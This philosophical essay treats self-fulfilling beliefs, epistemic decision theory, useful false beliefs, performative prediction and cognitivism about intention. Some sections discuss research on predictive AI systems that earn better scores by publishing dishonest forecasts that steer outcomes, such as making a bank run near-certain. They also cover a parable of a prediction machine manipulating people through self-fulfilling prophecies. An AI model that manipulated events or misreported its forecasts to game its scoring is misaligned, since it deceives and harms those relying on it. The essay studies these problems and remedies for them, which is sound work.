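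Greaves asks whether a different version of the theory would refuse this bribe. *Evidential* decision theory evaluates each act using the credences a person would have if she learned that she had performed it. *Causal* decision theory counts only what the act would bring about, judged by her present credences. *Deliberational* decision theory is a causal theory in which she also considers which act her deliberation is leading her towards, and revises her credences until they stop changing. Greaves takes this idea from Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius.

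The versions give the same results for Promotion and Leap, where a credence affects the chance directly, but not for Arrogance. If the man's credence that he is arrogant is 0.8, he may keep it under the causal theory, because changing it would not change his character and the quadratic rule is proper. But a credence of 0.8 is evidence that he is probably not arrogant. Under the deliberational version, he must take that evidence into account, and he settles at 1/2.

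In Embezzlement, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague stole money. Before she read some files, the colleague predicted her credence q in his guilt, and he is very good at such predictions. He then scrambled the files with probability q, so that each statement in them is as likely to be false as true. Otherwise, every statement is true. The numbers are the same as in Imps, but the colleague has already acted, so Charlie's belief cannot affect the files. If there are more than four statements, the evidential theory favours denying his guilt, because denial would be evidence that the files are unscrambled, but the causal theory does not, because denial would have no effect on them.

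The table gives the credence or credences that each version favours, with ten statements in Embezzlement and ten summerhouse children in Imps. The last column gives the fixed points.

| Case | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational | Fixed points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | any credence |
| Arrogance | 1/2 | present credence, whatever it is | 1/2 | 1/2 |
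| Embezzlement | guilt 0, each statement 1 | guilt 1, each statement at its present credence | guilt 1, each statement 1/2 | guilt 1, each statement 1/2 |
| Imps | child in front 0, each other child 1 | child in front 0, each other child 1 | child in front 0, each other child 1 | child in front 1, each other child 1/2 |

On all three versions, Emily should take the bribe in Imps, because her belief causes the other children to come out. The requirement to match the chance forbids this, because her beliefs don't affect whether a child is standing in front of her. The only credence that matches the chance is therefore 1, and each of the other children then has a 1/2 chance of coming out.

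### Where might the argument go wrong?

We can conclude that a rational Emily would deny what she sees only if we assume that rational belief aims at accuracy, that we should judge a credence by the results of adopting it, and that the eleven propositions about individual children are the right ones to score. Critics dispute each of these assumptions.

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, reject the choice of propositions, because someone with credences about eleven children is also committed to credences about every combination of them. One such combination is that the child in front of Emily is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If she believes her eyes, her credence in this is 1/2, and so is its chance. If she takes the bribe, it is certain to be true and her credence in it is 0. Taking the bribe makes her more accurate about other combinations,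 such as that the first two summerhouse children both come out. Joyce and Weatherson therefore score the 2,048 complete descriptions of which children are outdoors, and prove that this gives the same ranking as scoring every proposition that can be built from the original eleven.

If Emily is honest, she spreads her credence evenly over 1,024 descriptions, one of which is true, and her total penalty is about 0.999. If she takes the bribe, she gives a credence of 1 to a false description and 0 to the true one, and her penalty is 2, the highest possible for coherent credences. A similar result holds for any proper scoring rule that meets some weak conditions, and adding more children doesn't change this.

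Joyce and Weatherson also support this way of scoring with an everyday example. One weather forecaster is sure that a single storm will come, and gives it a 75% chance of arriving on Wednesday and a 25% chance of arriving on Thursday. Another predicts no rain all week. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, the first forecaster gets a penalty of 1.125, while the second, who missed the storm, gets only 1.

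This is a good reason to score comprehensively, but it doesn't rule out bribes. As Joyce and Weatherson say, their proof covers only a move to certainty in a complete falsehood. In one of their examples, a woman has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two propositions, which match the chances. If she raises the 0.9 to 0.91, the other proposition will become certain. Her expected penalty over the four possible combinations then falls from 0.59 to 0.18. A milder bribe in Imps also lowers the expected penalty. Suppose Emily doubts what she sees, but lowers her credence in the child in front of her only to 0.5, so that each of the others has a chance of 0.75. If she matches that chance and treats the children as independent, her expected penalty over the 2,048 descriptions is about 0.995, slightly below the 0.999 she would expect if she believed what she sees.

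Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, keep the aim of accuracy but reject the assumption that we should judge a credence by what results from adopting it. They distinguish the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it, because the two differ in direction of fit. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. Adopting a credence is like the man's shopping, which is mistaken if he buys margarine when his list says butter. Having a credence is like the detective's record, which is mistaken if it says butter when he bought margarine.

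According to Konek and Levinstein, taking the bribe would be a good way for Emily to get accuracy, if that was all she wanted, but it would leave her in an irrational state. She would then know that a set of credences just like hers, except with a credence of 1 that there is a child in front of her, was more accurate. Switching to that set would make the other children less likely to come out and so reduce her accuracy. But on this view, epistemic rationality depends on which state looks most accurate from where she is, and the effects of switching are irrelevant.

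Their test compares states by the accuracy a person estimates for them from her present credences. Usually the best estimate is the expected value. In that case, with a proper scoring rule, any coherent credences she has will have the highest estimated accuracy, so a credence of 0.9 in Promotion would pass too. To exclude it, we have to add that the candidate knows her chance is 0.1 and should use that figure in her estimate. Konek and Levinstein accept that estimates can differ from expected values when a person's evidential situation is unusual, so their theory allows such an addition.

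Carr gives up the aim of accuracy. She thinks that if a person had that aim, the consequences of her beliefs would matter, and she would have to be certain one way or the other about the handstand. Since it is reasonable to be uncertain, Carr concludes that rational belief must have a different aim, which is to fit the evidence. She admits that this creates a problem for the standard arguments for the probability axioms and for conditionalisation, which evaluate a set of credences even in possible worlds where the person doesn't have it. If a person has credence 1/2 that she will do the handstand, this method gives certainty of success an expected penalty of 1/2, because it counts worlds in which she fails. Yet she knows that if she were certain, she would succeed. Carr argues that the method doesn't measure the expected accuracy of anyone's beliefs, and that its defenders need to explain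 why it should guide us.

She also doubts that distinguishing acts from states can save the aim of accuracy in the handstand case. Responding to an earlier version of the distinction by Joyce, she points out that certainty of success is a good state once you are in it, so we can't praise the act of becoming certain and criticise the state that results. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants to forbid certainty there. But Konek and Levinstein could permit both certainty and a credence of 1/2, since each would fit the world it produced.

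### One norm or two?

"Match the chance that your belief produces" and "be as accurate as possible" are different norms. Both require the lowest expected penalty, (q − c)² + c(1 − c) for credence q and chance c, and they differ only in whether the chance is held fixed. To check whether a credence is a fixed point, we hold fixed the chance it produces and ask whether any other credence would be closer to that chance. To find the most accurate credence, we let the chance change with each credence we consider. When belief has no effect on the chance, the two procedures give the same answer.

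A believer could try to combine them by measuring accuracy as distance from the chance rather than from the truth. The second term would then disappear, and every credence in Leap would be equally good. Carr considers this in a footnote and objects with a case in which every credence except 0.79 makes the chance differ from that credence by 0.5, while a credence of 0.79 makes the chance 0.79. On this proposal 0.79 is the best credence, but she sees no reason to think that your evidence supports the proposition to exactly that degree. Her objection applies equally to the requirement that a credence be a fixed point. It has some force if evidence must come before belief, but the other credences are worse. If your credence were 0.6, you would know that the chance was 0.1, and your evidence certainly wouldn't support 0.6.

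Measuring accuracy by distance from the chance would not make the norms identical either. Emily could then match the chance for each of the ten children in the summerhouse whether or not she lowered her credence that there is a child in front of her, so the bribe would no longer gain her anything. But where there is no fixed point, as in the golfer's case, even the credence closest to the chance fails to match it.

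The best fixed point rule relies only on the requirement that your degree of belief match the chance, and the case for that requirement is stronger than the case for requiring the most accurate belief. If your degree of belief doesn't match the chance, you can work out that it is mistaken. If it matches but you could have been more accurate, you have made no mistake about the world you are in and have only failed to bring about one that would be easier to predict. It is hard to see why a patient deciding whether to trust a pill should care about that.

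## Why not hold, or publish, a useful belief that is not accurate?

The best fixed point rule first excludes every credence that doesn't match the chance, then ranks the rest by their consequences. Someone who cares mainly about results might want to skip the first step.

Suppose a violinist has an audition and her main problem is nerves. If her credence that she will pass is x, her chance of passing is 0.3 + 0.5x. The slope is only 0.5, so there is a single fixed point, at 0.6, and the rule leaves her nothing to choose. If she were certain of passing, her chance would be 0.8, so she would be overconfident but a third more likely to pass than at 0.6. Why, then, should she hold the accurate credence?

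### Can she keep a belief that she chose for its effects?

AlexMennen replies to this objection that nobody can choose such a belief for its consequences. The violinist would choose certainty because it would give her a 0.8 chance of passing. In relying on that figure, she is already treating 0.8 as the probability that she will pass. So her real credence is 0.8, and at that credence her chance is only 0.7.

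Her plan still works after one round of this reasoning, because 0.7 is better than 0.6, but the same reasoning applies again. If she relies on 0.7, her chance falls to 0.65, and if she relies on 0.65, it falls to 0.625. The sequence 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 halves its distance from 0.6 at each step. She can stop only at 0.6, where her chance equals the credence she relies on. A fixed point is *attracting*, as 0.6 is here, if nearby credences move towards it when they are corrected in this way, and *repelling* if they move away.

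The argument holds only if the credence she reasons from is the one that steadies her hands. This might be false if a feeling of calm is what helps her. Suppose breathing exercises could make her as calm as someone who was certain of success. Her chance would then be 0.8, and she could believe that it was 0.8, so she would get the whole benefit without believing anything false.

The assumption also fails if she can choose a belief and then forget why she holds it. Suppose a hypnotist can make her certain overnight that she will pass, and erase her memory of the visit. This evening her credence in passing is 0.8, which is correct, because she knows she will be certain tomorrow. Tomorrow her credence will be 1, but her chance of passing will still be 0.8. AlexMennen's argument doesn't apply, because she makes the choice with one credence and plays the audition with another. A teacher does much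 the same thing to a nervous pupil by telling her that she can't fail.

So the argument shows that a clear-headed person can't hold a false belief while regarding it as a useful falsehood, but not that she would be worse off if she had one. That depends on what else she does with it. The hypnotised violinist would accept a bet that pays her 10 if she passes and costs her 90 if she fails, although with a 0.8 chance of passing she loses 10 on average. She also has to avoid learning from experience, since one failed audition would show her that she had been wrong to be certain.

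### When false confidence pays

Compte and Postlewaite (2004), in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, describe how false confidence can survive experience. In their model, a lawyer decides whether to accept each case, knowing what he would have to give up to take it, such as other work. His chance of winning rises with his confidence, which is the share of wins in his mental record of past cases. After a loss, he sometimes blames unusual circumstances, such as a biased jury, and leaves the case out of that record.

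Suppose his chance of winning follows the violinist's formula and he discounts two losses out of every three. If his confidence is 0.9, his chance of winning is 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, so he wins 90 of 120 cases and loses 30. He remembers only 10 of those losses, so he thinks he has won 90 cases out of 100, which matches his confidence of 0.9. He never learns that he is overconfident because he doesn't remember the other 20 losses.

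His overconfidence makes him accept some cases that he should refuse, but it can still make him richer. Suppose a win is worth 1, the cost of a case is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and he accepts whenever the cost is below his confidence. With an accurate confidence of 0.6, he accepts 60% of cases at an average cost of 0.3, so he earns 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.18 per case offered. With a confidence of 0.9, his chance of winning is 0.75 and he accepts 90% of cases at an average cost of 0.45, so he earns 0.9 × (0.75 − 0.45) = 0.27. He loses money on average on the cases that cost more than 0.75, but he gains more than that by winning more of the others.

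Compte and Postlewaite conclude that biases like this one increase welfare when performance depends on a person's state of mind. A little overconfidence helps the lawyer because it improves his chances in every case, while he roughly breaks even on the extra cases it leads him to accept. Too much can lower his earnings. If his chance were 0.45 + 0.25x, the accurate confidence would again be 0.6, but he would earn most at 0.9 and slightly less if he were certain. The lawyer only chooses cases, using the confidence that his memory gives him, and does not choose his bias in order to earn more. The model assumes that confidence always helps, which was not true in some of the experiments described earlier.

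In other models, a false belief is worth having even though it has no effect on the chance. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the fact that people enjoy looking forward to good things. They suppose that people have whatever beliefs maximise their average well-being over time, including this pleasure. Optimism also leads to worse decisions, which limits how much of it is worth having. Suppose that overestimating a chance by e raises well-being by 0.2e through anticipation and reduces it by e² through mistakes. The best error is then 0.1, which gains 0.02 and loses 0.01. This illustrates their general point that a small bias usually has a first-order benefit but does only second-order harm. In their model, investors overestimate their returns and people with uncertain incomes are too optimistic.

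In Andrew Caplin and John Leahy's 2019 working paper "Wishful Thinking", a person chooses her beliefs to maximise her subjective expected utility minus a mental penalty, which grows as her beliefs move away from what the evidence supports. With their measure of that distance, she multiplies the odds of the good outcome by a factor that rises with the stakes. If she has a credence of 60% in a good outcome whose chance is 50%, doubling the stakes raises her credence to 69%. This is wishful thinking in the everyday sense, which the best fixed point rule forbids.

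A false belief can also benefit the person who holds it because of how other people respond to it. In "Biased-Belief Equilibrium" (2020), Yuval Heller and Eyal Winter study games in which each player may have a distorted view of what the other will do. Each player chooses the strategy that would be best if their own view were right. In equilibrium, neither player could get a higher actual payoff by having a different distortion.

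Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and its price is 12 minus their total output. If both owners have accurate beliefs, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one owner is convinced, whatever happens, that her rival will produce nothing. She produces 6, which would be best if she were right. Her rival knows this, so he produces 3, his best reply. The price is then 3, and she earns 18 while he earns 9. No other false belief would earn her more against a rival with accurate beliefs, and he can't gain from a false belief of his own, because nothing he does will change her output. Her false belief raises her profit only because he reacts to it. If he still produced 4, she would earn 12, less than the 16 she would earn with an accurate belief.

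No one in these models recognises that her credence is wrong and keeps it anyway. The models explain why habit, upbringing or evolution might leave people with false beliefs that serve them well, which is compatible with AlexMennen's argument. A forecaster, however, can believe one thing and publish another.

### A forecaster paid for accuracy

Suppose the violinist believes whatever her teacher predicts. If the teacher announces a probability x that she will pass, her chance is therefore 0.3 + 0.5x. An employer pays the teacher for accuracy, using the quadratic scoring rule from the previous section. For a forecast of x and a chance of 0.3 + 0.5x, the expected penalty simplifies to

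0.3 − 0.1x.

| Forecast | Chance of passing | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The teacher gets the lowest penalty by announcing that the violinist is certain to pass, even though the teacher knows the chance will be 0.8. Nothing forces the teacher to lower the forecast towards 0.6, because the teacher can keep a private credence of 0.8 while announcing 1.

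The false forecast helps the violinist only because of the numbers in this example. If the piece were harder and her chance of success were 0.2 + 0.5x, the expected penalty would be 0.2 + 0.1x. The teacher would minimize this penalty by announcing that the violinist was certain to fail. Her chance would then be 0.2, whereas an accurate forecast would have made it 0.4.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine whether a better scoring rule could prevent this, partly because some researchers have proposed building AI systems that only answer questions and make predictions. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, so honest forecasts are fixed points. They prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest forecast scores best in some cases, including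 cases where the slope of the response function is always below 1 and there is only one honest forecast. If a smooth response function were drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast would almost never be honest unless it gave some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

How dishonest the forecaster becomes depends on how much influence she has. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the gap between forecast and chance is at most the response function's steepest slope times the forecast's distance from 1/2. For the violinist's teacher, this limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 randomly chosen linear response functions, and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced. The functions were artificial, so we can't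 infer from this how large real forecasters' errors would be.

Their example of a bank run shows what such incentives could do. A newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected penalty of 0.09. A newspaper can do better than either by publishing a dishonest forecast. The best low forecast is about 0.03, with an expected penalty of about 0.078. But if the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 0.946 and the expected penalty is 0.054. If it cared only about its score, it would therefore make a run almost certain, even though it could have honestly announced a probability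 of 0.1.

Oesterheld and colleagues find a partial remedy for questions with two possible answers. If someone knows a limit on the slope of the response function, they can design a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. But the stakes must vary enormously. Such a rule might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule with the same guarantee can avoid this kind of imbalance. The rule would also still give the forecaster a reason to prefer either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, offers a simpler class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but only for two-answer questions with particular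 kinds of response function.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Research on machine learning has a related distinction. In a 2020 paper with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data that results from using it, no other model would have lower error. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have lower error when each is tested on the data that results from its own use. For the violinist's teacher, the stable forecast is 0.6 and the optimal forecast is 1.

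Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With suitable numbers, a stable model gives heads a probability of about 0.633, which is then the true probability. An optimal model gives it 0.7, but the true probability is then 0.65. "Optimal" here refers to the size of the error, not to whether the outcome is good for anyone.

One way to reach a stable model is to retrain repeatedly. Developers use a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to that data, and start again. If a teacher who began by announcing 1 did this with large groups of pupils, the forecasts would be 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on. The violinist went through the same numbers by reasoning when she tried to choose certainty, whereas the teacher corrects each forecast after seeing how many pupils fail their auditions. Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors prove that retraining converges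 to a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the data does not react too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes other cases, in which a stable model's error can exceed the optimal model's by any amount. In one example, the methods for finding stable models lead to the model with the largest error.

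Aiming for the optimal prediction makes sense if the error measures a harm that people want to reduce. But if the prediction is meant to inform people, the stable one is better, because they can believe the number as stated. The teacher's optimal forecast has a lower expected penalty only because it makes the audition easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues favour stability for this reason, and because a forecaster who only fits her predictions to events has no goal that would make her prefer one fixed point to another.

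A stable prediction can still be a bad one. Suppose a bank thinks an applicant is likely to default, so it charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. The bank's records could then agree with its prediction, even if he would have repaid a cheaper loan. As Perdomo puts it, the data that a stable predictor induces can't refute its optimality. In the bank run example, the first forecast determines where later ones end up. If a newspaper first announces 0.65 and then keeps correcting itself, its forecast will drift up to 0.9, but if it starts at 0.55, the forecast will drift down to 0.1.

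*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence results to a large class of learning methods. A method's *regret* is the amount by which its total error exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight. The paper proves that any method whose average regret per round shrinks to zero will converge to stability, though possibly to a stable mixture of models instead of a single one. So ordinary learning from error can be enough to make forecasters accurate about events they influence, but it won't necessarily lead them to the fixed point that is best for the people affected.

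In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), a company builds a machine that can predict almost anything, and an employee worries that it will manipulate people through self-fulfilling prophecies. One reply is that the machine has no wish to influence anyone, because its training only makes its predictions fit the data. The story then compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders bet on future events. Traders can profit by foreseeing an event, but also by betting on an event and then bringing it about. If parts of the machine compete for influence in a similar way, its training might favour parts that make their own predictions come true. The story doesn't prove that this would happen, but it identifies a weakness in the reply. Training on past data doesn't by itself guarantee that a forecaster will treat the world as something it can't change.

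### Can we pay forecasters only for matching the chance?

Forecasters can lower their expected penalty by manipulating the event, because part of that penalty depends on how unpredictable the event is. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes estimating that part and subtracting it, so that the penalty depends only on the squared gap between the forecast and the event's probability.

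This needs more than one outcome for each forecast. Suppose the teacher announces the same chance of passing to 100 pupils, all of whom follow the violinist's formula. If the teacher announces 1 and 80 pass, the squared gap between the announcement and the pass rate is 0.2² = 0.04. Subtracting the correction for chance variation, 0.8 × 0.2/99 or about 0.0016, leaves a penalty of about 0.038. If the teacher announces 0.6 and 60 pass, the gap is zero and the penalty is about −0.002. On average the penalty is 0.04 for announcing 1 and 0 for announcing 0.6, so the teacher does best with the honest announcement, 0.6.

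When there are several honest forecasts, each has an expected penalty of 0. The newspaper's honest forecasts of a bank run are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so it could publish 0.1 for the depositors' sake without increasing its expected penalty. It would then be applying the best fixed point rule to what it publishes. But it is difficult to find enough similar cases, because a newspaper can't observe the same bank on the same day a hundred times.

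Boeken and colleagues also suggest that forecasters predict what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. In one of their examples, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. There may be no single accurate forecast. But a forecaster can accurately state that cases will be high without distancing and low with it, because the forecast affects the result only through the government's decision.

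Conditional forecasts can give a forecaster a new reason to lie, as in an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work. A decision maker has two options, with success chances of 0.5 and 0.25, and takes whichever one the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first option and the forecaster's expected quadratic penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first option a 0.2 chance, the decision maker takes the second, so the false forecast is never tested. The forecast for the second option is accurate and its result is easier to predict, so the expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

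In this example, the decision maker could solve the problem by paying the forecaster for success instead of accuracy. The forecaster would then want the decision maker to take the better option. If the options are known to differ by at least some minimum amount, adding a small payment for accuracy will also make the forecaster correctly report the chosen option's chance of success. Another proposal, which Boeken and colleagues attribute to a 2025 paper by Rubi Hudson, is to have several forecasters compete so that one can gain only at another's expense.

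### The news network that shades its forecasts

Demski imagines a news network whose honest forecasts do harm. The network reports how many bank runs experts expect. It tries to be as accurate as it can and, when several reports would be accurate, chooses the one that leads to the fewest runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network predicted, so its reporters honestly raise the next forecast, which causes even more runs.

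The executives ask reporters to publish figures 10% below their honest estimates. Suppose an honest estimate is 100 runs and the actual number is always 5% above the published figure. Without the adjustment, the network publishes 100, there are 105 runs, and the next honest estimate is 105. With the adjustment, the network publishes 90, there are 94.5 runs, and the next honest estimate is 94.5. After ten weeks, the first policy would have raised the number of runs by about 63%, and the second would have cut it by about 43%.

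Demski has two objections to the second policy. The published figures are no longer the network's real estimates, so it is unclear why anyone should treat them as probabilities. Viewers may also notice the adjustment and reverse it. If they read a report of 90 as a forecast of 100, they will act as if the network had published 100, and there will be 105 runs again. He accepts that shading would work in some cases, depending on how the world responds to the forecast.

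Honest forecasting has an advantage over the violinist's hypnotist and the network that shades its figures. A forecast that matches the chance stays accurate when its audience learns how the forecaster chose it, as long as they keep responding to it in the same way. The network's adjusted figures work only while viewers believe they are honest, and each week's results give viewers another chance to discover that they aren't.

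## Is deciding what to do a matter of choosing what to believe you will do?

People also have beliefs about their own actions, and these beliefs usually come true. Someone who is certain that she is about to stand up normally stands up. The everyday explanation is that she decided to stand and therefore expects to. AlexMennen instead suggests the rule that you act the way you believe you will act. Under this rule, choosing an action amounts to choosing a belief about what you will do.

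### From choosing a belief to choosing an action

Suppose a traveller can take a train or a bus to a meeting. The train has a 0.8 chance of getting her there on time, and the bus a 0.6 chance. Arriving on time is worth 100 to her and late is worth 0, so the train has an expected utility of 80 and the bus 60. The ordinary rule of decision theory is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which here is taking the train.

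Now suppose she acts as she believes she will act. If her credence that she will take the train is p, she takes it with probability p. So f(p) = p, and every credence from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, as in Leap. Accuracy alone doesn't settle how she should travel, because if she is certain that she will take the bus, she takes it and is right, and the same is true of the train.

The best fixed point rule does give an answer. Her expected utility is 80p + 60(1 − p), or 60 + 20p. This is highest when p is 1, so she should be certain that she will take the train, and she then takes it.

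The same reasoning works for any finite number of actions. Let their expected utilities be u₁, ..., uₙ, and let M be the largest of these. A belief about what she will do is a list of probabilities p₁, ..., pₙ that add up to 1. Every such list is a fixed point, and its expected utility is

p₁u₁ + ... + pₙuₙ.

Since no u is larger than M, this sum is at most M(p₁ + ... + pₙ) = M. It equals M only if every action with a positive probability has an expected utility of M. So the best fixed points assign positive probability only to the best actions, and the ordinary rule follows.

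The proof also shows why mixing actions never helps here. The expected utility of a mixture is an average, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. A traveller who is equally likely to take the train and the bus has an expected utility of 70. If both were worth 80, every mixture would be worth 80 too.

The result holds even if people have no way of acting at random. If the traveller takes the train whenever her credence that she will take it is above 1/2, and otherwise takes the bus, the only fixed points are 0 and 1. The better one is still 1, certainty that she will take the train.

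It does require the outcome to depend only on which action she performs. If someone else responds to the probabilities themselves, as an opponent in a game may, a mixture can be best. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) mentions a predictor who rewards people for being uncertain what they will do. Suppose the traveller gets an extra 50 if p is neither 0 nor 1. Her expected utility is 129.8 when p is 0.99 and 129.98 when p is 0.999, but only 80 when p is 1. She can always do better by moving closer to certainty, so there is no best fixed point. The jump at certainty causes this problem, since there is always a best fixed point when f is continuous. Arntzenius thinks we can plausibly rule out such predictors, because the laws of nature are probably continuous and no physical system obeying them could respond to credences with a jump.

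### A robot motor that responds to a credence

An agent who follows FixDT, the decision theory built on the best fixed point rule, seems to need two decisions. First she selects a set of probabilities, then uses them to choose an action in the usual way. But if her actions follow her beliefs about what she will do, she needs only the first decision.

Imagine an engineer connects a robot's motor directly to the robot's credence that the motor will run. The motor might run with a probability equal to that credence, which makes every credence a fixed point. Or it might run if and only if the credence is above 3/4, which makes only 0 and 1 fixed points. Suppose running the motor takes the robot to a charger, which is worth 10, and staying put is worth 0. With either design, the best fixed point is 1, and once the robot settles on that credence, the motor runs without any further command.

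On this account, actions are parts of the world that respond to the agent's credences, not a separate category. Observations are the parts that influence those credences. A robot's motor, a placebo cure and a prisoner's release in King's Advisor differ only in how they respond to the agent's credences.

An outcome can, however, respond to an agent's credence without being under her control. If x is the robot's credence that the motor will run, an engineer could make the motor run with probability 1 − x. The only fixed point would be 1/2, as in Promotion, so the robot would have nothing to choose. The same is true if the motor runs with probability 0.25 + 0.5x. Being certain that the motor will run would raise the chance of its running to 0.75, but the only accurate credence is 0.5.

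An ordinary robot could get better results from the sluggish motor by sending it the strongest possible signal while believing that the motor had a 0.75 chance of running. A FixDT robot could do this too if the signal depended on a separate credence, such as its credence that it will send the strongest signal. It could then be certain about the signal and only 0.75 confident that the motor would run. People do something similar when they decide to try something they are not sure they can do.

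An agent using FixDT still makes a choice, because it has to compare the fixed points and settle on one. We can't explain this choice by saying the agent believes it will settle on that point, because we would then have to explain how it settled on that further belief. It is better to treat choosing credences as the one basic choice, which replaces the separate choices of outward actions.

### Is an intention a kind of belief?

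Philosophers came to a similar idea by asking what it is to intend something. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing themselves. A man writing to his sister doesn't need to watch his hand to know what he is doing. Velleman, who thinks that intentions are beliefs, uses epistemic freedom to explain how people can choose these beliefs.

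Reaber describes the general view, *cognitivism* about intention, as the claim that intentions are beliefs and practical reasoning is a form of reasoning about what is true. On a weaker version, an intention need not be a belief but always involves one, perhaps only the belief that you will try. If Velleman is right, AlexMennen's proposal is close to a literal description of deciding. On the weaker version, the traveller has a suitable belief whenever she intends to take the train, but that belief may not be what causes her to take it.

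Even someone who rejects both versions has to explain how people usually come to know what they will do when they decide to do it. Reaber finds it awkward to treat this belief as a response to evidence, because it arrives at the same moment as the decision. He suggests that it may be a spontaneous belief change, like the patient's jump to a credence of 0.9 as she swallows the pill. But if the agent couldn't predict the change, he notes, it may seem like something that happened to her rather than something she chose. The best fixed point rule offers a partial answer, because an agent who follows it has a reason for moving to a particular belief, namely that its outcome is best.

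The proposal works less well for beliefs about actions in the more distant future. Reaber mentions the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle as a possible reason to doubt that people can choose what to believe about their later actions. In the puzzle, someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You get the money whether or not you later drink it.

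If tonight's belief controlled tomorrow's action, you would have two fixed points to choose from. You could believe that you will drink, and get a million dollars and a day of illness, or believe that you won't, and get neither. Most people would prefer the first. But tomorrow afternoon you can choose again, and by then drinking won't affect the money, so it will be best to believe that you won't drink, and not to drink. If you can foresee this tonight, you can't accurately believe that you will drink. The rule gives you a choice of beliefs about an action only if your credence now determines what you do later.

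### Can you have a credence about a choice you are still making?

Some philosophers would reject the proposal regardless of which belief is best. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people don't have probabilities for actions they are free to perform or not. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On their view, the traveller has no credence about whether she will take the train while she is still deciding.

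*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) explains one argument for this view using the work of Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by the bets people are willing to make. We could measure the traveller's credence that it will rain by offering her bets on rain. But suppose we offer her a bet that pays 30 if she takes the bus and costs her nothing otherwise. The bus is now worth 90 to her and the train 80, so she accepts the bet and takes the bus. We can't infer from this how likely she previously thought she was to take the bus, because the bet gave her an extra reward for taking it.

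Ramsey distinguished things whose truth we are trying to discover from things we can make true or false. He allowed that people can predict their future choices, as when someone wonders whether she will keep up a course of action. But he thought this requires treating your future self as separate from you.

Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that the betting argument shows only that bets are a bad measure of these credences, not that the credences don't exist. Alan Hájek's 2016 paper "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" takes the same side. James Joyce, one of the critics of the bribe in Imps, went further and argued that we can't explain free choice without credences about our own actions. In his model, the traveller's confidence that she will decide on the train rises or falls as the train comes to look better or worse. Her deliberation normally ends when she is certain of one decision or the other.

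This would be wishful thinking if her beliefs had no effect on what she decided. Joyce thinks they are warranted because they make themselves true, so each increase in her confidence brings evidence that supports it. She may therefore disregard earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Even if she has taken the bus every day for a year, she need not believe she will take it today. Joyce calls this the *evidential autonomy thesis*.

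He also says that it is always a fallacy to reason that you should do something because you are likely to do it. So the probability of an action must not affect the calculation of its expected utility. The best fixed point rule satisfies this restriction in the traveller's case, because the train is worth 80 and the bus 60 at every value of p. If someone rewards her for hesitating, the value of an action does vary with its probability, but her reason for hesitating is then the reward, not the mere fact that she is likely to do one thing or the other.

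Liu and Price think much of this dispute is about words. Ramsey reserves "belief" for states that respond to evidence, so on his view the traveller forms an intention first and a belief about her action afterwards. Joyce counts a belief as part of the intention. Ramsey and Joyce agree that while she is choosing, she doesn't settle what she will do by studying evidence about herself.

Liu and Price trace this agreement to what the philosopher Richard Moran calls *transparency*. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not your state of mind. Likewise, if someone asks what you are going to do now, you normally think about what is worth doing. If you instead predicted your action from your habits, as you would a stranger's, you would no longer be deliberating.

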